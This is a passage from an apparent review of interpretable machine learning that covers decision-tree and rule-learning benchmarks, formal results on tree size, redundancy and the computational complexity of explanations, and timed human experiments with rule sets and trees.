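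The SPLIT method avoids most of the work of finding an optimal tree. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth, so a full search soon becomes too slow. SPLIT considers every combination of tests only for the top levels, and assumes that a greedy program will choose the rest. It then replaces the greedy branches with optimal ones. This works because the tests near the leaves of good trees tend to be the greedy choices, whereas a bad test at the root affects every prediction.

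Babbar and colleagues limited trees to a depth of 5 and had SPLIT search the top two levels fully. Its trees had about the same combined test error and size penalty as those from GOSDT, the optimal method described in the previous section. On Washington bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares GOSDT with greedy trees of maximum depth 6 on 79 classification datasets. The greedy trees predicted slightly better, but GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes. GOSDT also took roughly a hundred times as long to train. These findings are compatible with the earlier results, since a better search can find either a more accurate tree of the same size or a smaller tree of similar accuracy.

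### Comparisons across model families

The same benchmark covers several other families of models, with nine methods tested on 137 regression datasets and seven on the 79 classification datasets. The researchers counted nodes for trees and non-zero coefficients for linear models. They did not compare the interpretability of a tree with that of a linear model because they saw no consistent and objective way to do so. A tree with 12 nodes has the same count as a linear model with 12 non-zero coefficients, but a node and a coefficient are different things.

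For linear models, whether using fewer terms reduced accuracy depended on which terms were left out. LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, produced smaller models than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. When the researchers also let LASSO use squares and products of the features, it predicted better but needed many more terms.

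The most accurate regression method was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and can include some interactions between features. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, came close, and the difference was not statistically significant. Single trees and plain linear models did worse. In classification, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was clearly behind, but the researchers could not reliably rank the other methods.

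*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model.

### Rules written by a language model

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) use a language model to write the rules. Their program, CLIPPER, prompts the model with up to 100 labelled cases to write one rule as a short Python function. CLIPPER checks the rule against all the training data, then discards it or gives it a weight based on how reliably it picks out the right cases. It then puts more emphasis on the cases that the rules so far get wrong and prompts the model for another rule. The finished classifier makes predictions by adding up a default and the weights of the rules that apply, without using the language model.

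Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, a 1999 program that works in the same way but finds its rules by conventional search. With 100 training cases, the average error over seven datasets was 26.2% for SLIPPER and 24.8% for a version of CLIPPER that let the model check how many cases a draft rule covered. With 2,000 cases, SLIPPER had the lower error, at 21.3% against 22.2%. It also used fewer rules, averaging 8.9 against 11.8.

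The language model seems to help by supplying background knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of features and categories with meaningless labels, CLIPPER's error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. CLIPPER's advantage over SLIPPER was much larger on five collections of text, such as product reviews and spam messages. With 750 training documents, CLIPPER's error was 14.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%, but SLIPPER could only test whether particular words occurred, while CLIPPER could search the raw text for patterns.

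Across versions and training sizes, the median number of rules in CLIPPER's tabular models ranged from 4.5 to 13.5. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that people can inspect models of this size. But they point out that a single function may contain several operations, so the number of rules doesn't measure the effort of reading them.

### Why a small model often costs little

In many of these comparisons, the smaller model loses at most a point or two of accuracy. A common explanation is that many different models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose scores are within a chosen margin of the best.

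Random variation in the data makes ties in accuracy common. If a model is right in 85% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so another model that scores 84% may well be just as good. The more models fall within this margin, and the more they differ from one another, the more likely at least one of them is small. A small model can leave out any distinction that doesn't measurably affect its error.

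By this argument, a small model that loses little accuracy is likely to exist, but it is not guaranteed, because a Rashomon set could contain thousands of models that are all large.

Babbar and colleagues used a fast approximation to look for trees with a maximum depth of 5 whose total score, including a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, was within 0.01 of the best. They found 27 for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, 370 for the bicycle rentals and 850 for a dataset of spam emails. There can therefore be many good trees to choose from under a heavy size penalty, but these counts don't show whether any of them is as accurate as a large model.

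Having a choice of trees could matter to a reader even if they are all the same size. A doctor might prefer a tree that checks symptoms in the usual order, or one that relies on tests the hospital already does, and leaf count doesn't measure either of these qualities.

If small models lose little accuracy because of random variation, they should lose more as the amount of data grows, because more data makes smaller differences in accuracy detectable. The symbolic regression results in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* fit this prediction. The method's short formulas did especially well on small datasets but fell behind other methods on larger ones. They stayed small however much data there was, and extra training time did not help. The researchers suspect that the method's strict preference for short formulas prevented it from capturing finer patterns.

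### Where the cost is large

*Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* shows how much accuracy a small tree loses compared with XGBoost, a strong black box that combines the predictions of many trees. The study covers 21 classification datasets and limits each small tree to a depth of 4. It reports balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Average path length | Leaves |
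|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many trees) | 0.865 | – | – |
| MBNDT (new method) | 0.832 | 2.95 | 20.6 |
| CART | 0.822 | 3.42 | 10.3 |
| SPLIT | 0.790 | 2.54 | 6.1 |
| GradTree | 0.762 | 3.30 | 11.5 |

GradTree trains a tree by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks. MBNDT does the same, but its nodes can have more than two branches.

On average, a single CART tree with about 10 leaves is 4.3 points less accurate than XGBoost. The average hides large differences between datasets:

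| Dataset | XGBoost | Best of the four shallow trees | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.119 |
| Speech sounds | 0.873 | 0.798 | 0.075 |
| Telescope signals | 0.865 | 0.798 | 0.067 |
| Spam emails | 0.958 | 0.892 | 0.066 |
| Votes in Congress | 0.954 | 0.955 | −0.001 |
| Income | 0.780 | 0.796 | −0.016 |
| Bank marketing | 0.772 | 0.807 | −0.035 |

On 6 of the 21 datasets, the best shallow tree was at least as accurate as XGBoost. Choosing the best of four trees after seeing the test results somewhat favors the trees. Even so, all four tree methods were more than 11 points less accurate than XGBoost on electricity prices, where accuracy varied by less than a point between repetitions for both XGBoost and the best tree.

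Dataset size alone doesn't explain these differences. On the two largest datasets in the study, the best shallow tree was within about a point of XGBoost. The shape of the relationship between features and outcome must matter too, and simulations are useful here because the researcher knows that relationship.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *BRP-GABLE*, compared several rule-based methods on data generated from four known relationships. They measured size by the number of terms in the final model and the share of terms with only one condition. GABLE, the method with the fewest terms, predicted worse than their new method for every relationship and every type of outcome.

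When the true relationship was linear in each feature, the rules-only version of the new method needed more terms than the version that could also use linear terms. Rules can only approximate a slope with a series of steps, so they need many terms where a linear model needs one coefficient. When the relationship was a smooth curve, the new method was much more accurate than GABLE but kept more terms than the other rule-based methods. A low limit on the number of rules is therefore likely to reduce accuracy substantially when the outcome changes gradually.

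The choice of accuracy measure also affects how much accuracy small models appear to lose. SPLIT does worse than CART in the shallow-tree benchmark, although it was designed to improve on greedy trees. On the income data, its balanced accuracy is 0.554, and predicting the same outcome for everyone would score 0.5. In their own paper, Babbar and colleagues have SPLIT minimise plain error, which a tree can keep low by neglecting the rarer outcome. If SPLIT also minimised plain error in the benchmark, much of its shortfall is due to being scored on a different measure.

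SPLIT may also have been limited to smaller trees than its rivals. On all 21 datasets, its trees average at most 8 leaves and at most 3 tests per path, which are the limits for a tree of depth 3. If it did not use the fourth level, the benchmark compares smaller trees with larger ones, and SPLIT's lower accuracy is weak evidence of the quality of its search.

### Lower depth with more in each node

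A count can also fall because each counted unit contains more. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked the language model to write a whole classifier as a single function instead of adding one rule at a time. Their rule count for this version shows only whether the program kept the function, so a function with a dozen branches would count as one rule.

An MBNDT tree can also be shallower than an ordinary tree that makes the same splits, because its nodes can have more than two branches. One node can sort patients into four age groups: under 30, 30 to 50, 50 to 70, and over 70. An ordinary tree would need three tests on two levels to do this, first at 50 and then at 30 or 70. At a depth of 4, an ordinary tree can have at most 16 leaves, while a tree with four branches per node can have 256. An ordinary tree could need a depth of 8 to make the same splits as that larger tree.

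To find out what the extra branches contribute, the researchers varied the maximum number per node and kept the depth limit and most other settings the same:

| Maximum branches per node | Balanced accuracy | Average path length | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.820 | 3.22 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 3.12 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 0.832 | 3.09 | 23.3 |

Going from two branches per node to four shortens the average path by 0.13 steps, or 4%. By path length alone, the four-branch tree is the most interpretable of the three, but someone checking the whole tree would have to read 23 leaves instead of 9 or 10. The gain in accuracy comes entirely from allowing a third branch.

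The contrast is greater on some individual datasets. For the telescope signals, MBNDT's trees average 77 leaves and CART's about 15, but the average path is shorter in MBNDT's trees, at 3.60 steps compared with 3.98.

Some of the leaves in such trees are easy to remove. In a version of MBNDT without a penalty for leaves, the researchers deleted every branch that no training case had reached. This cut the average number of leaves from 60.7 to 22.9 and left the balanced accuracy at 0.823. Penalizing leaves also helped up to a point. With a moderate penalty, the trees had fewer leaves and were more accurate than with no penalty. But even the strictest penalty tested left an average of 13.4 leaves, more than any of the other three methods produced.

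A four-way split can reasonably be counted as one step, because people often look up an age group in a table and may find the right row at a glance, without two or three separate comparisons. Someone who only wants to trace one patient's path might then find MBNDT's tree easier to follow than an ordinary one. This depends on how people read such nodes, which the study did not test. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* reports both path length and the number of leaves, states that neither is enough to establish human interpretability, and recommends also counting thresholds and running studies with people.

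Babbar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable and, among trees with the same number of leaves, preferred the deeper ones. If readers of MBNDT's trees have the same preferences, the extra branches make the trees harder to read because they add leaves and reduce depth.

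## What can be proved about size and ease of explanation

Some results about size can be proved by logic alone, so they hold for every model of a given form, whereas benchmarks cover only the models that particular programs learned from particular data. For example, one can prove how large a tree must be to match a given set of rules, and how few of the tests on a path are enough to guarantee the prediction at its end.

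### One policy as rules and as a tree

Suppose a clinic admits patients who have both A and B, or both C and D, where each letter stands for a symptom. Two rules of two tests each describe this policy:

- if the patient has A and B, admit;
- if the patient has C and D, admit.

By default, the clinic sends everyone else home. A decision tree for the same policy can start by testing for A. It then has 7 leaves and a depth of 4:

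| Path | Prediction | Tests on the path | Tests that guarantee the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | admit | 2 | A, B |
| A, not B, C, D | admit | 4 | C, D |
| A, not B, C, not D | send home | 4 | not B, not D |
| A, not B, not C | send home | 3 | not B, not C |
| not A, C, D | admit | 3 | C, D |
| not A, C, not D | send home | 3 | not A, not D |
| not A, not C | send home | 2 | not A, not C |

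The paths contain 21 tests in total, while the two rules contain 4. Every tree for this policy has at least 7 leaves, so a better learning program could not find a smaller one. The four symptoms play the same role, so we can assume the tree tests A first. If the patient lacks A, the tree must still test whether C and D are both present, which takes 3 leaves. If the patient has A, any of the other three symptoms could still decide the outcome, so the tree needs at least three more tests and therefore at least 4 leaves.

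The gap grows quickly with the number of rules. Ten rules of this kind, with no symptoms in common, contain 20 tests, but a tree that makes the same predictions needs at least 1,024 leaves. Every path that ends with a patient being sent home must identify a missing symptom in each of the ten pairs. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to lack exactly one symptom from every pair. Two patients with different combinations of missing symptoms can't reach the same leaf, because they lack different symptoms in at least one pair. Testing either symptom in that pair would separate them, and a path that tests neither can't show that the pair is incomplete.

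Converting a tree to rules is easy by comparison, since each leaf gives one rule. A researcher who counts rules would therefore call the ten-rule policy simple, while one who counts leaves would call it far too complex, even though the predictions are the same.

### Sufficient reasons and redundant paths

The last column of the table gives a sufficient reason for each prediction, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. For a patient with A, C and D but not B, the path is twice as long as the reason, because it includes all four tests even though C and D alone are enough for admission.

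*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls a path redundant if it tests features that a sufficient reason can leave out. Five of the seven paths in the clinic's tree are redundant. The paths contain two to four tests, but every prediction has a sufficient reason with exactly two.

A penalty on size can't remove these tests. The test for A is irrelevant to the patient with C and D, but it decides the outcome for a patient who has B and neither C nor D.

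Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions every tree has redundant paths, and that a path can be longer than its reason by any factor. The ten-rule policy shows how this can happen. With any tree for this policy, a patient could have the first symptom tested in each pair and lack the second, until the last test. The tree can't stop before then, because an untested symptom could still complete a pair. If the patient has the 20th symptom, it completes a pair and the clinic admits the patient. The path has 20 tests, but the reason includes only the 2 symptoms in that pair.

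Redundancy is also common in practice, according to Izza and colleagues, who found it in trees from textbooks, research papers and several learning programs. One of their examples is a tree from GOSDT, which minimizes the sum of error and a leaf penalty. A path in this tree tests five features, but two are enough for the prediction, so 60% of the path is redundant.

A program can shorten a path quickly. It removes each test in turn and puts it back if an input that passes the remaining tests could reach a leaf with a different prediction. Izza and colleagues describe three methods that take polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. In their experiments the running time was negligible.

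They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. This seems too strong, since their own methods let a hospital display the short reason next to the tree. But their results show that path length is a poor measure of how long a justification has to be. It is still a sensible measure of the work of using the tree, because someone following it by hand has to go through all four tests before finding out that only two mattered.

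Izza and colleagues also argue that unnecessary tests could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. That is plausible, but the proofs concern only trees and don't establish any effect on doctors.

### Redundancy and conflict in learned rules

Trees repeat tests partly because their paths can't overlap. The clinic's two rules both apply to a patient with all four symptoms. In the tree, only one path can apply, so the paths for C and D must also include the condition that A or B is missing. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree without redundant paths must correspond to a minimal set of rules that don't overlap, and they consider functions with such a set of rules very unlikely in practice.

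Rules in a set may overlap, which is a problem when they make different predictions for the same case. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, looked for such conflicts and for two kinds of redundant test. A test is locally redundant if the rest of the rule already implies it. For example, "age over 30" is locally redundant in a rule that also requires "age over 50". A test is globally redundant if removing it would extend the rule only to cases that other rules with the same prediction already cover. In the clinic's tree, "not A" is globally redundant in the path for patients with C and D, because other paths already admit patients with A, C and D.

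Conflicts between rules and redundant tests both affect whether a reader can use a rule as an explanation. Siala and colleagues prove that if a rule applies to an input and conflicts with no other rule, its tests are a sufficient reason for the prediction. If there are also no conflicts among the other rules and the rule has no redundant tests, every test in that reason is needed. These results cover rules whose tests each fix a feature at one value, such as "colour is blue".

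They then checked models from standard tools. The table leaves out models whose analysis took more than an hour.

| Program | Models with a globally redundant test | Average share of such tests in those models | Conflicting pairs among rules with different predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn (classification trees) | 175 of 175 | 33% | none, by construction |
| IAI (optimal classification trees) | 135 of 177 | 10% | none, by construction |
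| Orange (rule sets) | 13 of 115 | about 0% | 50% |
| Boomer (rules that vote) | 20 of 164 | about 0% | 99% |

Only the rule sets have conflicts, and almost all the redundant tests are in the trees. Siala and colleagues suggest that optimal trees tend to be less redundant, because the IAI trees had less redundancy. But the IAI trees were also smaller, with 17 leaves on average compared with 35, so size could account for some of the difference.

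The figure for Boomer is not as bad as it looks, because the program is designed to add up the votes of many overlapping rules. But this design means that no single rule is a reason for the prediction. Someone who finds a rule that applies still has to know what all the others contribute, and neither the number of rules nor their length measures this.

Explanations that a separate program produces for a black box can also conflict. The well-known method Anchors explains each prediction with a rule meant to be nearly sufficient for that prediction. Siala and colleagues collected such rules for four kinds of model on three datasets. Among pairs of rules with different predictions, both rules could apply to the same input in between 0.25% and 9.4% of cases.

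### Limits on depth, rules and clauses

Because of the differences between trees and rules, the same limit on size can be strict for one and loose for the other.

Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, uses rule sets to describe which people benefit most from a treatment. He notes that a tree of depth L can always be rewritten as at most 2 to the power of L − 1 rules of length L, but that the reverse doesn't hold. His example has two rules of three tests each:

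- if not Z, and Y, and X, then treat;
- if not Z, and Y, and W, then treat.

A tree needs a depth of 4 to make the same predictions. But a limit of 4 also allows trees that correspond to eight rules of four tests each. Chiu concludes that anyone who wants trees to be as expressive as short rule sets has to accept some unreadable trees.

The argument counts against limiting depth alone. A chain that tests Z, Y, X and W in turn makes the right predictions with only 5 leaves, so a limit on leaves could allow this tree and exclude most of the large ones. But a limit on leaves wouldn't help with the ten-rule policy either.

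Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, looks for rules that a shop assistant could state in one sentence, such as offering a discount to customers who live in Chicago and have bought nothing for thirty days. The sentence joins clauses with "and", "or" or "exclusive or", and its complexity is the total number of clauses. He proves that a tree of depth n can represent any sentence with n clauses. Adding "and D" to a sentence means splitting every leaf that predicts "yes" with a test for D, and adding "or D" means doing the same to every leaf that predicts "no", so each clause adds at most one level to the tree.

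A sentence with n clauses can't represent every tree of depth n. For example, a tree of depth 2 can have one test at the root and a different test on each side, which makes three clauses. Zhang and Chiu therefore agree that a depth limit allows more complicated models than the same limit on clauses or rule length.

Zhang limits sentences to five clauses, based on a review of research on explanation. But the number of clauses doesn't measure everything that makes a sentence hard to understand. His construction groups clauses from left to right, so "A and B or C and D" means "((A and B) or C) and D", which requires D of every customer. Most people would probably read it as the clinic's two rules, "(A and B) or (C and D)", which is a different policy with the same number of clauses.

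### A boundary that a tree can only approximate

Some functions require long trees and long rules but can be written in one line in another form. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a boundary along the line y = x. A linear model can represent it with one inequality, y > x. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate the line with a staircase, and Sheh and Monteath claim that a person would learn no more from the resulting rules than from the weights of a neural network.

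They don't calculate how many rules the tree needs, but this is easy to work out. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. Each leaf covers a rectangle. If the part of the diagonal inside it spans a width of s, the rectangle contains an area of at least s²/2 on each side of the diagonal, so the leaf is wrong on at least that much whatever it predicts. The widths add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal. A tree with m leaves is therefore wrong on at least 1/(2m) of the data.

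A tree needs 50 leaves to reach an error of 1%, and 500 to reach 0.1%. It can reach these error rates by cutting the square into equal vertical strips and testing y once in each. A reader could not learn from any of its leaves that the model simply compares two numbers.

Linear models have limits too, and no linear inequality can express the clinic's policy. The weights of A and B must add up to at least the threshold for admission, and so must the weights of C and D, so the four weights total at least twice the threshold. But the policy does not admit patients with only A and C or only B and D, so each of those pairs must total less than the threshold. The four weights would then total less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. The number of coefficients in a linear model and the number of leaves in a tree therefore depend as much on the shape of the relationship as on how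 complicated it is.

### Ranking model classes by computation

One way to compare such different models is to ask the same questions of all of them and see how much computation the answers take. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define one model class as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering it belongs to an easier class of computational problem. They consider models that turn yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no prediction, and ask four questions:

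- **Minimum change.** Can changing at most k features of this input change the prediction?
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** Does this prediction have a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- **Checking a reason.** Is this particular set of features a sufficient reason?
- **Counting completions.** If some features are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to "yes"?

The last question is, in effect, how likely a "yes" is when every combination of the remaining features is equally probable. Barceló and colleagues compare decision trees (and a more general kind of diagram in which branches can merge), linear models with a threshold, and multilayer perceptrons, a basic form of neural network.

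| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No known method for solving the problems labelled NP-complete or coNP-complete avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

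A small scoring system shows why the first two questions are easy to answer for linear models. Suppose symptoms P, Q, R and S are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the clinic admits anyone with at least 6. A patient with all four has 11. We can find the smallest sufficient reason by taking symptoms in order of points, highest first. P alone guarantees only 5 points, but P and Q guarantee 8, which is enough. Removing symptoms in the same order gives the minimum change. Without P the patient still has 6 points and is admitted, but without P and Q the patient has only 3, so two symptoms have to change.

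Counting the inputs that lead to a given decision is harder for a linear model than for a tree. It requires finding which combinations of points reach the threshold, and with many features there are too many to list. Each leaf of a tree covers a known share of the inputs. In the clinic's tree, the three leaves that admit patients cover 4, 1 and 2 of the 16 possible combinations, a total of 7.

Trees do worse on minimum sufficient reasons. This is consistent with the fast methods of Izza and colleagues, which find a reason from which nothing can be left out, but which need not be the smallest. Suppose a policy admits patients who have A, or who have both B and C. For a patient with all three, A alone is a sufficient reason. B and C together are another, and neither can be left out. A program that starts by removing A will end up with the longer reason. To be sure of finding the smallest, it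 may have to try a great many combinations.

Which of the two simpler model classes is more interpretable therefore depends on the question. Linear models are more interpretable when judged by minimum sufficient reasons, trees are when judged by counting, and the two are tied on the other two questions. Multilayer perceptrons never do better than either, which fits the common view of neural networks, but counting is in the same complexity class for them as for linear models. Barceló and colleagues show that the two still differ in approximate counting, since a program can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a multilayer perceptron.

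They also prove, under an assumption about a finer scale of difficulty, that finding the minimum change is harder for a restricted kind of network with 36 layers than for one with 6. This supports the idea that depth makes networks harder to explain, but only for very large differences in depth, so it doesn't show whether adding a seventh layer would matter.

### Global explanations and ensembles

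The questions so far concern a single prediction. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask which features are enough to determine the prediction for every possible input. Finding the smallest such set is harder than finding the smallest reason for one prediction in linear models but easier in trees, and the order of the two model types reverses again.

The scoring system shows why this is difficult. If the clinic raised its threshold to 7 points, symptom S would never affect a decision, although someone reading the list of points would naturally assume that it matters a little. S could change the decision only for a patient with exactly 6 points from the other symptoms, and no combination of 5, 3 and 2 adds up to 6. With dozens of features, checking whether any combination adds up to an exact total is an NP-complete problem. For a tree, it is enough to check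 whether any two leaves with different predictions differ only in the feature in question.

*What Makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. It finds that explaining an ensemble can be intractable even if each model in it is tiny. For ensembles of trees, the number of trees makes a large difference. Three trees with 20 leaves each have at most 8,000 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one, but each additional tree of that size multiplies the maximum by 20.

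Small ensembles of linear models don't have this advantage. If one model requires at least 100 points and another at most 100, both output "yes" only when the total is exactly 100, which leads to the same hard problem. These results are a reason for caution about scores based on average rule length. In the comparison described earlier, random forests outscored single trees partly because their rules were shorter, but a large forest can be hard to explain even when its rules are short.

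### From hard to compute to hard to understand

These results can reasonably be treated as evidence about people. If a computer can't find an exact reason in an acceptable time, software can't show it to a reader, and the reader is unlikely to find it unaided. Siala and colleagues make a similar point about rules, arguing that people would have to solve NP-hard problems by hand unless someone computes the explanations.

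But this argument concerns the worst case as models grow. Finding the smallest sufficient reasons is NP-complete for trees in general, but those for the clinic's tree, shown in the table above, were worked out without a computer. We can infer little about a tree with 7 leaves from a proof that some large trees are very hard to explain.

A problem can also be easy for a computer but hard for a person. Counting completions takes polynomial time for a tree with a million leaves, and finding the smallest sufficient reason takes little more than sorting for a linear model with 10,000 features, but nobody could do either by hand. The definition that Barceló and colleagues use also applies to whole classes of models, so it ranks the tree with a million leaves as high as the tree with 7. It therefore can't replace counts of size when a researcher has to choose between two trees.

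To draw conclusions about understanding from results about computation, one has to assume that a reader's difficulty grows with the number of steps the best program needs. This assumption is least convincing when a program does the work and the reader sees only the result, because a reason with two tests looks the same whether finding it took a millisecond or a week. Barceló and colleagues don't make this assumption. They present their work as a comparison between a formal notion of interpretability and common beliefs about it, and they say that their notion isn't the definitive one.

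The results on redundancy need a weaker assumption, that people understand shorter reasons better. An experiment could test this with the patient who has A, C and D but not B. One group would see the four-test path and another only "C and D", and both would be asked whether the clinic would still admit the patient if A were absent. Only the second group could work out the answer from what it sees, because the four-test path doesn't show what happens to patients without A.

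## Timed experiments with people reading rules and trees

Researchers can test whether smaller models are easier to use by giving people rules or trees of different sizes, asking questions about them, and recording how long each answer takes and whether it is right. These experiments take much more work than counting leaves, so each one covers only a few sizes and a few kinds of question.

### Rule sets about aliens

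Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran six experiments with rule sets, which they call decision sets. They wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one property at a time, and made them resemble the output of a learning program.

The rules describe fictional aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. In the recipe version, the rules state which foods an alien likes in which circumstances, and in the clinical version, which drugs suit which symptoms. Both the condition and the recommendation can contain several terms. For example, one rule recommends either spices or vegetables with grains for an alien that is either calm or nodding while the sun shines.

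Each participant did three tasks:

- simulation, where they saw the alien's circumstances and the rules and chose a recommendation that would suit the alien;
- verification, where they also saw a recommendation and had to say whether it would suit;
- counterfactual reasoning, where one of the circumstances changed and they had to say whether this affected the answer.

Lage and colleagues ran three experiments in each version. One varied size, using sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with one rule per line and 2 or 5 terms in each recommendation. Another varied the number of cognitive chunks from 1 to 5. The third always used 6 lines and varied how often the relevant conditions appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times.

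The six experiments recruited 900 people, 150 for each, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants earned $3 for about 19 minutes' work and were told to put accuracy before speed. The analysis covers only 367 of them, between 52 and 70 per experiment. Of the others, six were excluded for taking more than five minutes on a single question and the rest for failing the practice questions. Most of those who remained were from the United States or Canada, were under 50 and had a degree. The results therefore describe only people who can handle logical rules after a short tutorial, a group that leaves out more than half of those recruited.

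The table shows how many seconds each change added to the response time, for correct answers only. Bold figures are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Change to the rules | Clinical | Recipe | Total over the range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | **1.17** | 1.01 | 8 to 9 |
| One more term in each recommendation | **2.35** | 1.57 | 5 to 7 |
| One more cognitive chunk | **6.04** | **5.88** | about 24 |
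| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 1.90 | 0.88 | 3 to 6 |

The paper's text contradicts its results table on the effects of lines and terms. Both effects were significant only in the clinical version according to the table's p-values, but in the recipe version according to the text. The same contradiction appears in the shorter, peer-reviewed account, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). Three other statements in the text are reversed in the same way, so the labels of the two versions were probably swapped in either the text or the table. The estimates are similar in both versions, so this doesn't change the main findings.

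The task affected response time more than the number of lines did. In the size experiment, a counterfactual question took 21 seconds longer than a simulation question in the clinical version and 14 seconds longer in the recipe version. Going from 2 lines to 10 added less than 10 seconds.

No change to the rules significantly affected accuracy, but the task did. In the size experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions in the clinical version, and lower still in the recipe version. Lage and colleagues think the instruction to put accuracy first made people take longer over difficult rules instead of making mistakes. In their pilot studies, people under time pressure guessed, and accuracy fell sharply. Someone who has to use a long rule set in a hurry may therefore make more mistakes, but the six experiments didn't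 test this.

Lage and colleagues also didn't vary rule length in the usual sense, the number of tests in a rule's condition. They varied the length of the recommendation because readers could scan the conditions quickly but had to read the whole recommendation. Most classifiers predict a single outcome per rule, so they have no equivalent of the extra terms in a longer recommendation.

### Repeated conditions and overlap

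Lage and colleagues conclude that repetition has relatively little effect, and that researchers should worry less about overlap between rules and more about length and new concepts. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The estimated time added by one repetition is about the same as that added by one line, and the p-values are consistent with an effect of three seconds per repetition in the recipe version and five in the clinical one. Repetition ranks last partly because they varied it over only three steps, while the number of lines rose by eight.

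Repetition and overlap are also different, although Lage and colleagues treat them as equivalent. In the earlier example of overlapping rules for older patients with a cough and for smokers, removing the overlap put a test for age in all three resulting rules. In this case less overlap means more repetition, so the experiment can't show whether penalizing overlap helps readers.

### The cost of a new concept

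In these experiments, a cognitive chunk is a condition made up of several inputs that can occur in more than one rule. An explicit chunk has a name. For example, a rule set could define "restless" on one line as "coughing, or sneezing at the weekend" and use "restless" in the other rules. An implicit chunk has no name, so each rule that uses it repeats the full condition.

Each additional chunk added about 6 seconds to the response time. People were 13 seconds faster in the clinical version and 8 seconds faster in the recipe version when the concepts had no names. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, since names shorten the lines.

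Sets with named concepts may have taken longer partly because each definition takes up its own line. They averaged three extra lines, but at about a second per line, this explains only about 3 seconds of the difference. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers may prefer to find the answer in one long line rather than two short ones, or that names make a set harder to scan.

Participants also had no chance to become familiar with the concepts. Every question concerned a new alien, and a name they had just met was one more thing to look up, whereas a doctor already knows what the name of a common syndrome means. Lage and colleagues cite a study of logic programs by Schmid and colleagues (2016), in which recognisable concepts sometimes made simulation faster. Names may therefore help specialists even though they slowed these participants down, as one would expect from Doshi-Velez and Kim's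 account of chunks. Lage and colleagues recommend testing whether the result changes when people know the concepts or use them more often.

The figures of 6 seconds per chunk and 1 second per line aren't directly comparable. Each extra chunk added a step to the reasoning, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that participants had to work through every chunk to get the answer. An extra line in the size experiment often took only a glance, because readers could skip any line whose condition obviously didn't apply.

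The result on names also bears on which measure to use. Replacing repeated conditions with a name gives a rule set more lines, each shorter. People take longer with this version, so the number of lines is a better predictor here than average line length, which would suggest that they take less time.

### Trees about animals

The difference between text readers can skip and steps they have to take also matters for trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 98 questions of data-mining experts, other IT specialists and students in Slovenia and Croatia. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all the questions and the others did only the first task.

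The trees sort animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects. They have 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches at each node. Participants did four timed tasks:

- classify an animal from a list of its properties;
- explain what would have to change for the tree to put the animal in a different class;
- validate a statement about a class by checking it against the tree;
- discover an unusual property, such as a bird's being flightless.

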